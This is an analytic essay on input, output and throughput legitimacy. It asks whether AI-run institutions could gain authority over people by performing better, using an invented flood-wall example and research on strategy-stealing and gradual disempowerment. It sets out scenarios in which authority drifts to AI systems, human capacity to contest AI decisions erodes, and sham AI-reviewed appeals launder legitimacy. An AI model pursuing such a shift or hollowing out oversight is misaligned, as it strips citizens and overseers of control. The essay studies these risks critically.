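# Input and output legitimacy, and whether AI could earn authority by performing better

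## What legitimacy from procedure and legitimacy from results mean

Political legitimacy is what gives people a reason to obey a government's decisions, including the ones they dislike. Two imaginary towns on the same river both need a flood wall. In Northbank, an elected council spends four years on the project. The councillors hold hearings, lose a vote, move the wall to spare a row of houses, and end up with a lower wall than their engineers wanted. In Southbank, a minister gives the job to an appointed agency of hydrologists, who study the river for six months, choose a higher wall in a better place, and make forty families sell their homes. Northbank floods a little most winters, while Southbank stays dry.

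If a resident asks why she should accept a decision, the council can point to the vote she cast and the hearing she attended. The agency can point to the common need for a wall and to its fitness, as an expert body working under rules, to judge where one should go. The council is appealing to what political scientists call input legitimacy, which comes from procedures that make government responsive to the wishes of the governed. The agency is appealing to output legitimacy, which comes from arrangements that reliably produce effective solutions to their common problems. Most governments rely on both. Central banks, the European Union and one-party states with fast-growing economies rely more on results, as would any government that handed its decisions to AI systems on the ground that they decide better.

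### Belief in a right to rule, and the right itself

Whether the forty families accept the agency's authority is a separate question from whether they should. An institution has sociological legitimacy when people accept its authority as rightful, and surveys, tax compliance and riots are all evidence of whether they do. It has normative legitimacy when it has a right to rule, whatever people believe, so no survey can settle whether it is legitimate in this sense.

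The sociological sense of legitimacy goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber. In the early twentieth century, he argued that force alone is a poor foundation for lasting rule, and that people obey steadily when they believe the ruler's commands are rightful. He sorted the grounds of that belief into tradition, the personal charisma of a leader, and legality, meaning that the ruler came to power and acts under accepted rules. A Weberian can call a cruel dynasty legitimate and mean only that its subjects believe in it, without approving of it. The political scientist Vivien Schmidt also defines legitimacy by belief. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010), she writes that institutions have legitimacy to the extent that citizens believe them morally authoritative and therefore comply voluntarily, even against their own interests and desires.

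Philosophers mostly study the right to rule itself. *Political Legitimacy*, an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, describes two disputes among them. Some judge institutions by the procedure through which they reach decisions, while others judge them wholly or partly by the values their decisions realise. Philosophers also disagree about whether the grounds for choosing between these views are moral, such as freedom or equality, or epistemic, meaning how well a procedure tracks the right answer. Whether legitimacy requires democracy depends on how these disputes are resolved. An argument that AI could earn a right to rule by deciding better would have to succeed on epistemic grounds.

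Wiesner and Harfst's *Conceptualizing legitimacy* describes normative theorists and empirical researchers as two camps and proposes to reconcile them. There is a case for this, because a belief in legitimacy is a belief about a right, and philosophers can examine the reasons people give for it. But the normative and empirical senses of legitimacy require such different evidence that treating them as one leads to mistakes. The families might hate an agency that has the right to move them, and a town might love a mayor who falsified the flood records.

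### Easton and the two kinds of support

The terms "input" and "output" came to this subject from systems theory, through the American political scientist David Easton's 1965 book *A Systems Analysis of Political Life*. In Easton's model, a political system takes in demands, such as calls for a wall or a tax cut, and support from the society around it. Schmidt notes that citizens give support through elections and also through their sense of identity and their belief that the system is legitimate. The system's outputs are decisions and actions. People's reactions to these return to the system as new demands and as stronger or weaker support. Easton said little about how officials turn demands into decisions.

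Easton's model describes flows and does not claim that responsiveness or good results give anyone a reason to obey. It also distinguishes two kinds of support, and much of the later argument about performance depends on this distinction. Specific support is approval that depends on satisfaction with current results. Southbank's residents give it to the agency each winter that their cellars stay dry. Diffuse support is attachment to an institution even when its results are bad. Northbank's residents show it if they are angry at the council after a flood but still think it is the proper body to decide about walls.

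The lecture slides *Political Support* list Easton's three objects of support: the authorities (whoever holds office now), the regime (the offices themselves, with their rules and values) and the political community (the people who share a government). Voters who vote out a council withdraw support from the authorities but may still be content with the regime. The slides describe diffuse support as a durable reservoir and divide it into legitimacy and trust. Legitimacy here means that a system's values fit a person's own, and trust is a general expectation that people hold without waiting to see each result.

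Easton returned to the subject in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975), just after the Watergate scandal had driven an American president from office. He asked whether Americans were moving from distrust of particular presidents to distrust of all presidents. Although the two differ little in wording, he observed, such a change in attitude could be traumatic for a political system.

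By then other researchers had tried to measure diffuse support and found it difficult. The political scientists Murphy and Tanenhaus, studying public opinion on the US Supreme Court, treated it as the degree to which people think a court does its overall job impartially and competently. Easton pointed out that Muller's rival typology would class this as a kind of specific support, which might explain why the measure correlated unexpectedly well with people's views on particular policy issues. He also cited Citrin and Elkins, who reported that survey measures of political trust strongly reflect what people think of the politicians then in office.

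This makes it hard to know whether performance can create lasting authority. Suppose a survey asks Southbank's residents whether the agency is competent, and nine in ten agree. They may have a settled trust in the agency that would survive a flood, or they may only be reporting that there hasn't been one. Their answers would look the same in either case until a flood came. Easton allowed that specific support can turn into diffuse support over time, and Muller's surveys linked performance with belief in a regime's legitimacy. Whether this conversion happens on a large scale is still in dispute. Researchers who compare democracies with one another tend to find stronger support for democracy where government is more effective, but those who follow the same countries over time have found little sign that one produces the other.

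### Scharpf's two arguments for obedience

Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, gave Easton's terms "input" and "output" a different meaning, using them for two types of argument for obeying. He drew the distinction in a 1970 book on democratic theory and developed it in later work up to *Governing in Europe* (1999), which is how most students of the European Union know it.

In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) starts from Abraham Lincoln's phrase in the Gettysburg Address, "government of the people, by the people, for the people", and asks why it should create a moral duty to obey. One reason lies in "by the people". Binding decisions should come from the authentic preferences of the governed, so that people who obey the law are obeying their own will. Another lies in "for the people". Some problems, such as floods, are beyond individuals, markets and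 voluntary cooperation. A community that can use the powers of government against them has more control over its fate, and that gain justifies obedience. "Of the people" concerns who belongs to the community, and Scharpf thought both arguments presuppose an answer to that question. A majority can bind a minority only where the two regard each other as members of one "we".

Scharpf set out the weak points of each argument. Input arguments are hard to sustain when people disagree. Government by consensus is easy to justify, since nobody can complain of what she agreed to, but where interests conflict, the search for consensus may block every effective solution. Majority rule avoids the blockage, but its defenders must then explain why the losers should submit, and they cannot do so if the majority is hostile or merely selfish. The hope that public debate will make voters public-spirited is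 also hard to reconcile with elections, because campaigns reward winning office over finding the truth.

According to output arguments, government for the people must be both restrained from abusing its power and able to act effectively, but these requirements conflict. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, traced this tradition from Aristotle and Montesquieu to the *Federalist Papers*, the essays of the 1780s in defence of the US constitution. Its writers feared both self-interested rulers and tyrannical majorities, so they favoured divided powers, independent courts and guaranteed rights. Yet every safeguard tends to add someone with a veto, and more vetoes make effective action harder. British governments face few such obstacles, whereas Germany's many veto points have made reform very difficult.

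Scharpf defines output legitimacy as trust in institutional *arrangements* that people think will generally produce effective solutions to common problems and keep power from being abused. A run of good results does not amount to output legitimacy, though his readers often miss this. In a 2003 note responding to critics, he wrote that output legitimacy should not be equated with "output satisfaction".

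Scharpf starts from the purpose of legitimacy. People need a decision justified only when it damages interests they care about, and praising its results doesn't help then, because the results are what they object to. The forty families know that the wall works. They might be moved by learning that the agency's mandate is public, that its members cannot profit from the land, that a court hears appeals, and that next time the burden may fall on somebody else. These are facts about structure and procedure, so output legitimacy in his sense already includes a good deal of procedure. It differs from input legitimacy in the purpose of its procedures, which is to secure the common interest rather than to transmit people's wishes.

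Scharpf's account mixes the two senses of legitimacy described above. In 1998 he spoke of arguments that can establish a moral duty, which is the normative sense. In 2003 he spoke of shared beliefs that spare a free society from having to choose between ineffective government and a police state, which is Weber's sense. The definition fits both, so a claim that an institution "has output legitimacy" is ambiguous unless its author says whether people do trust the arrangements or would be right to.

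The size of the sacrifice matters too. Scharpf (2004), in *Legitimationskonzepte jenseits des Nationalstaats* (roughly, concepts of legitimation beyond the nation state), ranked decisions by how much justification they need, using simple types from game theory:

- Pure coordination needs least. Whether a country drives on the left or the right hardly matters so long as everyone does the same.
- More is necessary where everyone wants a rule but the possible rules favour different people, as in divorce law or in disputes between landlords and tenants.
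- Dilemmas are demanding for another reason. All firms may gain from a common environmental standard while each gains still more by cheating on it, so somebody has to enforce the rule.
- Zero-sum conflicts need most. Welfare benefits paid from general taxation, or a military draft that falls only on young men, take from some people what they give to others.

Output arguments are strongest where a decision makes some people better off and nobody worse off, which economists call a Pareto improvement. An official can then truthfully tell each person that she does not lose on balance, but cannot say this to the losers in a zero-sum conflict. The official could argue instead that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in principle. Scharpf replies that this does not explain why the losers should accept it as a reason. He thought government beyond the nation state had to rely almost entirely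 on output arguments, and he concluded that there they could not justify violating salient interests. If he is right, an institution's better performance can do much to legitimate technical regulation but much less to legitimate taxation or conscription, however good its decisions are.

### The looser idea of performance legitimacy

Performance legitimacy is a popular term related to Scharpf's, but it lacks most of these conditions. It means a ruler's reliance on results, such as growth and order, as the main ground for acceptance. Writers on authoritarian states use the term often, especially about China. Such a ruler argues, for example, that a doubling of living standards is reason enough to accept their rule.

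The two ideas have different implications when results turn bad. People who trust an arrangement can treat a failure as one bad outcome from a generally sound process. People who accept it only for its results have no such reason to keep accepting it, and in Easton's terms they only ever gave it specific support. The ideas also differ over abuse. Good results so far are some evidence that a ruler is able, but weaker evidence about how he will behave once his interests and the public's diverge. The output tradition invented courts and divided powers to guard against abuse in that situation.

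Writers use "output legitimacy" inconsistently, and the looser sense appears even in discussions of Scharpf. Schmidt, summarising him, calls output legitimacy a performance criterion centred on institutions' ability to govern effectively. She also fairly objects to relying on arrangements alone. Some defenders of the European Union, she argues, seem to assume that a policy must be good because independent regulators made it, or cannot be bad because many parties could have vetoed it. Neither conclusion follows. On her account, policies have to work and to fit citizens' values as well as their interests. Good results still seem precarious without sound arrangements, so anyone who claims output legitimacy for an institution, human or artificial, should give evidence of both.

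### What happens between input and output

Schmidt's own contribution concerns the middle that Easton left blank. Throughput legitimacy comes from the quality of the process between input and output. Schmidt's version covers the efficiency of that process and, more importantly, its accountability, transparency and openness. Accountability means that policymakers respond to the public and can be held to answer for their decisions. Transparency means that citizens have access to information. Openness means that organised groups in society can reach and influence decision-makers. Schmidt added government *with* the people to Lincoln's government of, by and for the people.

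Southbank's agency could do well on all of this without holding an election. It could publish its model of the river, explain why it rejected the cheaper site, meet the homeowners' association and change its plan in response. Northbank's elected council could do badly if the real bargaining happened in private before the hearing opened.

Schmidt admits that the boundaries of throughput legitimacy are unclear. An association that presses its case inside the agency's consultation counts as throughput, but the same association lobbying elected politicians looks like input, and if its proposal becomes policy it starts to look like output. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (2019) calls the term an umbrella concept, covering criteria that need not occur together in practice, since an institution may be open but slow, or efficient but opaque. It also argues that throughput does not replace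 input and output legitimacy. The category is still useful for decisions by machines, because a system can give excellent answers that nobody outside it can follow, and neither "by the people" nor "for the people" quite describes what is missing then.

### Whether responsiveness and results compete

Many writers on the European Union assume a strict trade-off between public voice and good decisions, in which a society can only gain more of one by accepting less of the other. They usually take this idea from Scharpf, and some of his passages support that reading, such as his remark about consensus blocking effective solutions. He also recommended against making the Union more effective by moving to majority rule, because he thought it would lack legitimacy.

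Scharpf's full position is more qualified. In 2003 he accepted that there are trade-offs but denied that performance in one dimension could fully make up for deficits in another. A year later he wrote that within the nation state, input and output arguments complement and reinforce each other because both rest on the same political institutions. Elections, for example, express what voters want and also frighten office-holders into serving the common interest, since no government can know in advance which of its failures voters will punish. Without elections, the input argument fails and the output argument loses one of its main safeguards.

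Claudia Sternberg made a broader case that the two depend on each other. In *Political legitimacy between democracy and effectiveness* (2014), she questioned the assumption of an inherent trade-off and proposed that input and output legitimacy necessarily go together, in a relationship that people keep remaking through public argument. She supported this partly with conceptual analysis and partly with an interpretive history of how the European institutions talked about their own legitimacy from the 1950s to the early 2000s. That history is good evidence of what officials claimed but less direct evidence of what citizens believed. It also cannot rule out a trade-off in a particular decision, such as the time Northbank lost by holding hearings.

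Sternberg's conclusion looks strongest on the question of what a good result is. Southbank's wall counts as a success if dry cellars for the town are worth more than forty homes. Somebody has to make that judgment, because it can't be settled by hydrology. If the residents had no part in it, the agency "performs better" only by its own standard. Schmidt reports a related point from the theorist Furio Cerutti, that performance can legitimate a government only if people hold values that lead them to prize that performance. A policy may fully meet its own goals and still offend the people it was meant to serve.

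Democracies already contain many bodies that look like Southbank's agency, and their publics mostly tolerate them. But legislators set the purposes of a national central bank or regulator, and a later majority can reverse its choices or end its independence. Schmidt says that such bodies operate in the "shadow of politics", and that elected institutions lend them the input legitimacy they lack. Their record shows that people accept expert decisions that politicians could overrule, but not whether people would accept rule by results if nobody could overrule it. The European Union's central bank and court come closer to being bodies that nobody can overrule.

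An AI-run institution is one whose decisions are in fact made by AI systems, whoever formally owns or heads it. Such an institution might outperform its human rivals without holding elections or being overseen by elected officials. Would people then give it their allegiance, deferring to it and siding with it against slower human-governed institutions, even though no property had changed hands? If they did, would its results have given it a right to rule, or only made people willing to follow it?

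## How better results could move authority to AI while resource shares stay the same

One reason to expect people to keep control of their institutions is that they own almost everything. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano examined an argument of this kind in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). If AI systems whose goals people do not share control 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%, humans might hope that about 99% of the long-run future goes the way they like. Jessica Taylor, another researcher in the field, had supplied the reasoning. The humans can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems hold. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI systems do, then by symmetry all hundred parties should end up with equal shares, 99 of them held by humans.

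The argument depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which gives the essay its title. Under this assumption, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a matching strategy that would win them about as much *flexible* influence. "Stealing" here means copying. Influence is flexible when its holders can decide later how to use it, as they can with money or computing power. Christiano included flexibility in the definition because people do not yet know what they will want in the distant future.

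He said he had no clean proof of the assumption, but he thought it plausible enough to serve as a default, so that the useful work would be to look for ways it could fail. He thought so mainly because most methods of gathering resources work equally well for anybody. If an unaligned AI gets rich by trading shares, an AI that serves people can make the same trades on their behalf. Any side with at least as many potential allies can also copy a strategy that relies on allies, so a majority can copy a minority even where the minority could not copy the majority. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* illustrates the idea with a utilitarian and a machine that wants only paperclips. Both gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they eventually make with them.

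Wei Dai, who debated Christiano in the essay's comments, thought "default" was too strong. He argued that an AI that respects its users' present wishes will also respect their mistakes, and that a common mistake is to misunderstand a subtle strategy and so fail to copy it. This matters for institutions because a council that wants to copy a better-performing rival has to know why the rival performs better.

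Christiano listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. The most obvious is that people may never learn to make AI systems pursue human goals, which would leave them without an equally able AI to do the copying. Two others are closer to the subject of legitimacy. Institutions such as companies and governments may follow their own agendas, so that the people formally in control do not steer them. Some causes may also be easier to argue for than others, so that equal budgets win unequal numbers of converts. In the comments he added a case that he thought probably belonged in the essay, in which people give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

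The list omits earned legitimacy. This resembles the last two cases, but an institution that wins acceptance through its results needs no persuasion campaign, because people can judge its work for themselves. They can also keep everything they own and simply use it as the institution directs. If the humans who hold 99% of the world's resources all deferred to one AI-run institution about how to use them, property records would not change.

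### Five steps from better results to lasting authority

Northbank, the invented town whose elected council spent four years on a flood wall, can show how this might happen. Suppose that the council hires an AI-run river authority to operate the pumps and issue flood warnings. The town keeps the wall, the pumps and the land. The argument then runs as follows:

1. **The AI-run institution delivers better results.** The pumps start on time, the warnings are accurate, and cellars that used to flood stay dry.
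2. **People notice this and credit the institution.** Residents put their dry cellars down to the authority and not to a run of mild winters.
3. **They transfer their allegiance as well as their custom.** When the council and the authority disagree about clearing a street, residents follow the authority. If the council votes to dismiss it, they protest.
4. **Human-governed bodies cannot match the results without giving up the procedures that make them legitimate.** The council could decide as quickly only by dropping its hearings and votes.
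5. **The shift outlasts a later fall in performance.** The authority misjudges a storm, and residents still regard it as the proper body to decide about the river.

The closest published argument is in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025). It builds on the economists Acemoglu and Robinson, who argued that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are both strong enough to check each other. The paper argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. Surveillance could make the state despotic, or the state could fade as it loses legitimacy relative to private actors empowered by the technology. The second path looks much like the five steps, except that the authority might go to companies run by people, and those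 companies would probably have grown richer along the way.

The argument starts with a forecast that AI would govern better than human officials, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to believe it. Officials work limited hours and can absorb only so much information, while AI systems could analyse data continuously, implement new regulations almost at once and apply a policy the same way every time. A state that ran its administration, police and courts this way might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. These are inferences from what AI could do, since no state has yet tried it. They are more convincing for running pumps than for setting taxes, because residents agree on what counts as a dry cellar but disagree about what counts as a fair tax.

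People can only give credit for benefits they can see, and the benefit of not building on a flood plain may take thirty years to show, whereas a dry cellar is easy to notice. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that information systems tuned to attract attention will reward institutions for responding to visible crises, while prevention loses its staff and money. If so, the institution that earns the most credit may not be the one that prevents the most harm. AI may also receive some credit before it produces any results. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) traces AI's authority to confidence in its design and to its apparent neutrality, as well as to demonstrated efficiency.

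The third step is much bigger. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* offers a human parallel, noting that privately owned airports tend to be much nicer than public ones. Private companies do not have to respect people's rights as governments do, yet people give up rights to them every day, in casinos that track their drinking and in homeowners' associations with fussy rules. According to the essay, reputation, competition and explicit contracts make such companies easier to trust.

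All of this is good evidence that people will accept an institution without public procedures when it serves them well, but weak evidence of allegiance to it. A traveller who lets an airport search her bag has not taken the airport's side against her government. She can fly from somewhere else next time, and if the airport breaks its contract she will go to a public court. The example would support step three only if passengers sided with the airport when the court ruled against it.

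Step four depends on Carlsmith's distinction between two handicaps. One is the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue a given set of values, which technical research might remove. The other comes from the values themselves, and it would remain even if every AI did exactly what its owners wanted. His examples include moral prohibitions, which rule out some moves a rival can make. He thinks the second handicap is the cleanest way to understand the worry that Kulveit and colleagues raise. Northbank's commitment to hearing people out is a handicap of this second kind. The council can buy the authority's flood model, but it cannot hold a meaningful hearing in a second, because residents need time to read the plans and argue.

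It is unclear how large the handicap is. Some of Northbank's four years went on hearings, and some presumably went on lost paperwork and waiting for the engineers. A council can reduce delays like the lost paperwork and the waiting without giving up anything that makes it legitimate. Step four holds only for the part of the gap that would remain after those delays were cut.

The fifth step has the least evidence behind it, because it requires Easton's specific support to become diffuse support on a large scale, and researchers disagree about whether that happens. *The Digital Gorilla* calls efficiency and apparent neutrality brittle foundations, which suggests that an AI-run body would lose its standing quickly after a visible failure. People might keep relying on that body anyway because the council no longer knew how to run the pumps, and the shift in authority would then persist without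 any attachment to it.

### An invented example with numbers

A small calculation shows how much the argument depends on what people care about. All the numbers in it are invented. Each body has two scores between 0 and 1, one for input and one for output, and each resident gives input a weight *w*, also between 0 and 1. The resident's overall rating of a body is

*w* × input + (1 − *w*) × output.

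Each resident gives a weight of *w* to input (having a say) and 1 − *w* to output (results). The council scores 0.8 on input and 0.5 on output, so its rating is 0.5 + 0.3*w*. The AI-run authority scores 0.2 on input and 0.9 on output, so its rating is 0.9 − 0.7*w*. The ratings are equal when *w* is 0.4, and residents with a lower *w* prefer the authority. If *w* is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the town, that is 40% of residents.

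The cut-off is the authority's lead in output divided by the sum of that lead and the council's lead in input, or 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.4. If the council adopts AI tools and its output rises to 0.8, the authority's lead shrinks to 0.1 and the cut-off falls to 0.1 / 0.7, so only about 14% of residents prefer the authority. If instead the council changes nothing, but residents refuse to accept any body with an input score below 0.3, however good its results, the authority's share falls to zero because its input score is 0.2.

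The result depends on the weights being spread evenly. If everyone's weight lay between 0.3 and 0.8, the authority's original share would be 20% instead of 40%. The formula also lets keeping enough cellars dry make up for any missing vote. Scharpf denied that performance on one side could fully compensate for a deficit on the other, and the minimum input score is a crude way to represent his view. In surveys, many people refuse to let AI decide certain matters at all, which suggests that such minimums exist.

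The calculation measures preference, which is weaker than allegiance, and does not by itself support the fifth step. If the authority's output drops from 0.9 to 0.5, matching the council's, nearly everyone returns to the council at once, because it offers equal results and more of a say. The shift lasts only if something else has changed in the meantime. Suppose the council's engineers have left for other jobs and its output has fallen to 0.3. The authority then keeps 25% of residents, although it performs no better than the council did at the start.

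### Whether human institutions can copy the performance

The obvious reply to the five steps is that human governments can use AI too. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman discussed how trustworthy AI advisers, far more capable than any person, could transform how people are governed, and how credible advice from them could have helped countries avoid the COVID-19 pandemic. Northbank's council could likewise ask an AI system for the best pump settings and the best line for the wall, then hold its hearing and vote. This is hybrid decision-making, in which AI recommends and people decide, and it is what strategy-stealing would look like in government. In the invented example, hybrid decision-making cuts the authority's following from 40% to about 14%.

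The reply is strong wherever the human institution was slow or poorly informed for reasons unrelated to its procedures. The council can get better forecasts without holding fewer elections. It also does not have to fully match the AI's results, since residents who value a say will accept slightly worse results in exchange for one.

It is unclear from the reply whether the council would still be making the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who keep their formal powers but increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and even what the existing law is. If Northbank's councillors approve all of a hundred recommendations because none of them can follow the reasoning, the AI is in effect running the town. The council's input score would then have fallen, even if residents took a while to notice. The councillors could instead overrule the AI often enough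 to keep real control, but they would give up some of the gain in output. Copying therefore succeeds to the degree that people can judge a recommendation with less time and skill than it takes to produce one. That is plausible for a line on a map, which residents can walk along and engineers can test, but less plausible for a budget with thousands of interacting parts.

### Whether a majority can simply stop it

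The humans in Christiano's example could also use their 99% to shut down the unaligned systems. A majority that can do this does not need to match the minority's methods. Northbank's council can cancel the contract, and the authority owns nothing it could use to resist.

This reply does well in the invented example. With weights spread evenly, the middle resident cares equally about input and output, so a majority prefers whichever body has the higher total. The council's total is 1.3 and the authority's is 1.1. Even with a perfect output score of 1, the authority would have a total of 1.2 and a share of about 45%, so better results alone cannot win it a majority. It could get one only if the council's output fell below 0.3 or if the authority's input score rose.

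How authority moves to AI depends largely on whether people choose together or individually. A person can change where she gets a contract arbitrated or a medical question answered without a majority's agreement. If 40% of a country's people stop using the public courts, those courts may lose the judges, money and attention that made them worth keeping, without the other 60% ever voting on it.

Majorities also face competition from other countries. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on people for defence, economic planning or regulation to fall behind countries that give more power to AI, so a majority that wanted to keep human institutions might have to accept a weaker position in the world. Governments could agree to keep certain decisions in human hands, and Carlsmith thinks such coordination is the right remedy for arms races, in which every party would be better off if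 all of them held back. It would work less well with a government that was content to let AI decide, because that government would not think it was losing anything by racing.

The larger problem is that the reply takes the majority's wishes as given. In Christiano's argument, humans oppose the unaligned AI, and their numbers are a defence because they want to use them against it. Under the five steps, some of those humans come to support the AI-run institution and would vote against closing it. A majority could easily stop the process at step one, and perhaps at step two, but after step three there may be no majority for stopping it.

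### Power without a recognised author

A third reply is that good results may not win people's allegiance. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that performance does not guarantee legitimacy in the sociological sense, because people also care about who made the rules, whether they can follow the reasons for a decision, and whether they can challenge it. He thinks even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy.

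His main evidence is social media. The platforms made it far easier to reach an audience, speak and organise, but the public came to question why a few companies should set the rules for speech. Meta, the owner of Facebook, responded by setting up an Oversight Board, which works rather like a court and publishes reasoned rulings on what the company may take down. Abiri accepts that such a body can improve how a company moderates speech, but it cannot justify the company's power over speech, because no political community ever gave the company that power.

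Social media supports his objection to step three, since the platforms have billions of users who feel very little allegiance to them. It gives weaker support to his claim about resistance. He sees a real prospect that audiences would leave and regulation would intensify, but although regulators have been active, the large platforms still set the rules and people still use them. Social media is also an imperfect test of whether better performance earns authority, because many critics thought the platforms performed badly, for instance by spreading falsehoods, and most of them distrusted the profit motive. The public might be more receptive to an AI-run public service with no shareholders.

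Abiri proposes three principles for making AI's power acceptable:

- **Integration** means placing the rules for AI in venues that a community already regards as entitled to make rules, such as a legislature, a public agency or a code that a regulator supervises.
- **Familiarity** means explaining the rules in forms people already know and trust. He suggests plain-language rulebooks, a public log of changes and short statements of reasons.
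- **Contestation** means guaranteeing a credible second look, with published deadlines, an impartial reviewer who can see the records, and remedies that correct mistakes.

An AI-run institution could meet much of this by itself. Northbank's authority could send every household a clear letter explaining a decision within seconds and hear an appeal overnight, which the council could never afford to do. Abiri himself cites survey research by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that legality alone, without independent courts or guaranteed rights, raised the perceived legitimacy of policies in China, including online censorship, and that signs of fair treatment raised it more. If reasons and appeals raised the authority's input score from 0.2 to 0.45 in the invented example, it would win 53% of residents and also clear the minimum of 0.3.

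Integration is different because the authority cannot grant it to itself. A body that the town already recognises has to adopt the authority's rules and keep the power to change them. If the council does so, the authority becomes something like a national central bank, with a mandate that politicians could rewrite. Abiri's remedy therefore makes an AI-run institution legitimate by placing it under a human-governed one, and people's allegiance to it would depend on their allegiance to the council. The five steps work only if people are satisfied with the letters and appeals and do not mind who wrote the rules. Abiri predicts that they will mind, and that systems built without addressing this will face resistance and then erratic regulation. He also warns that organisations can hold consultations and appeals that change nothing, though he expects people to see that they are for show.

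### A state that no longer depends on its citizens

Legitimacy is only one of the things that tie a government to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with another, the government's need for them. A state needs their taxes, so it has a reason to educate them and keep the economy productive. It also needs them as soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse an order. In their account, this dependence may do more than voting to keep states roughly in line with what people want, but few people notice it because no state has ever been without it.

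AI could remove the state's dependence on its citizens. If AI systems did most of the economy's work, tax revenue would come mainly from their profits. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce the need for people willing to enforce orders, and could let a state stop protests before they began. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted the law, citizens might need AI help just to find out what it required of them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state with "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income. These governments do not have to tax their people, so they can ignore them, and they can buy the loyalty of the army and the wealthy.

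The comparison is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Norway was an established democracy before it grew rich on oil, and it remained one, so existing institutions can survive a government's financial independence from its voters. But a state that ran on AI would not need human police and clerks, as the oil states did.

The five steps of earned legitimacy work only if people approve of the AI-run institution, because its authority comes from their deference. By contrast, a state that no longer needs its citizens can disregard their disapproval. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, income also moves from workers to AI systems and their owners, whereas the five steps could happen in an economy where people still earned and owned what they do now.

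The two could follow one another. Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage at which an AI-powered state looks efficient and even benevolent while elections continue but matter less and less. Good results would give people little reason to object while their objections still counted. They warn that redistribution has a similar problem, because a state that supports people who have lost their incomes to AI also gains leverage over them. By the time performance declined, the state might no longer need anyone's approval. This would look like step five from outside, but people would be obeying because they had no alternative, which Weber would not have called legitimacy.

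### Trust where nobody can check

The five steps assume that people judge an institution by results they can observe. Sahoo proposes that trust in AI may instead be strongest in matters too complex for people to verify. He argues that institutions hand decisions to AI partly to gain legitimacy, because a system that pursues a stated objective seems more objective than an official using her own judgment. Errors would also be hardest to catch in those complex matters, and he calls this combination the legitimacy paradox.

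If results earn authority, Northbank's residents should trust the authority most with the pumps, where a mistake floods their homes by morning. If Sahoo is right, they should instead trust it most with the hundred-year plan for the river, whose results none of them will live to see. Sahoo argues for the paradox but gives no data on what people trust.

Abiri expects the opposite reaction to complexity. He writes that when people cannot tell why a system made a decision, even a correct one looks arbitrary to them. Both reactions are plausible, and which one occurs may depend on who loses. Residents might accept a river plan that none of them understands, but if it condemns one resident's house, she will want reasons, even if her neighbours are still impressed by the system. This would fit Scharpf's observation that people need a decision justified when it damages their interests.

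Sahoo is also suspicious of the appeals that Abiri recommends. He describes "legitimacy laundering," in which an institution opens a public register of objections and appears to review each one. This reassures people, who do not notice that the reviewers are also AI systems and that objections almost never succeed, and the institution can then delegate more to AI. The share of appeals that change a decision is therefore a better sign that people can really contest decisions than the existence of an appeals office.

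His paper does most for the fifth step, because it models how an institution loses the ability to take its decisions back. Let *C* be the human capacity to contest AI recommendations. Each year,

next year's *C* = this year's *C* × (1 − 0.08 × *D* − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused),

where *D* is the share of decisions that AI makes without human deliberation. If Northbank delegates half of its decisions and its engineers keep practising on the rest, it loses 4% of its capacity a year and takes about 17 years to lose half. If it delegates everything and lets the engineers' skills lapse, it loses 17% a year, and half is gone in under four years. In Sahoo's simulations, capacity falls past the point of recovery after about 18 years. Appeal registers and similar safeguards postpone this to about 25 years without preventing it.

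These dates deserve little weight. Sahoo took the rates of loss from research on outsourcing, organisational memory and individual skill, and nobody has measured them in governments that delegate to AI. The equation also has no term that would let capacity grow, so any steady delegation must erode it, and the irreversibility is built into the model. Towns can hire and train people, and some have taken back water systems that they once contracted out.

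The underlying point is still sound, and it matters for both step four and step five. A council that no longer understands its pumps cannot tell whether to dismiss the body that runs them. Sahoo proposes reserving some important decisions for human deliberation even where AI would decide better, because people lose the ability to govern when they do not use it. Under this proposal, Northbank would have its own engineers run the pumps for part of every winter and accept that a few cellars would get wet as a result.

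## China and Singapore: public support earned by performance

The Chinese Communist Party has ruled China since 1949 and has never held a national election it could lose. The usual explanation for its survival is that people accept its rule because of the growth, public services and order it has delivered. Birney (2017) calls this the conventional wisdom in *Beyond Performance Legitimacy* but disputes part of the explanation.

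The Party has an obvious interest in the claim that its performance has earned public support, and its propaganda routinely cites a long-running Harvard survey in which large majorities approve of the government. Many foreign scholars make the same claim. *Economic Legitimation in a New Era* (Eaton and Hasmath, 2020) places China in a wider pattern, citing research that rulers in the non-democracies of the former Soviet Union appeal to their citizens' economic welfare more often than to ideology, founding myths or rules.

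Chinese academics have been less confident that growth is enough to sustain the Party's legitimacy. Eaton and Hasmath cite two reviews of Chinese scholarship on the subject. In articles from 2002 to 2007, half of the authors called growth a crucial part of any strategy for maintaining legitimacy. In articles from 2008 to 2012, only 21% saw growth as the key. The reviewers may have counted differently, but the second, Zeng Jinghan, reported near agreement that the state needed some other foundation, above all what Weber called legality. The scholars feared that success, as well as a slump, could weaken the Party's legitimacy. People who no longer worry about having enough to eat may start to expect fair treatment, which is hard for a ruler to provide if he keeps his allies loyal with contracts and jobs.

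### Evidence that better services raise support

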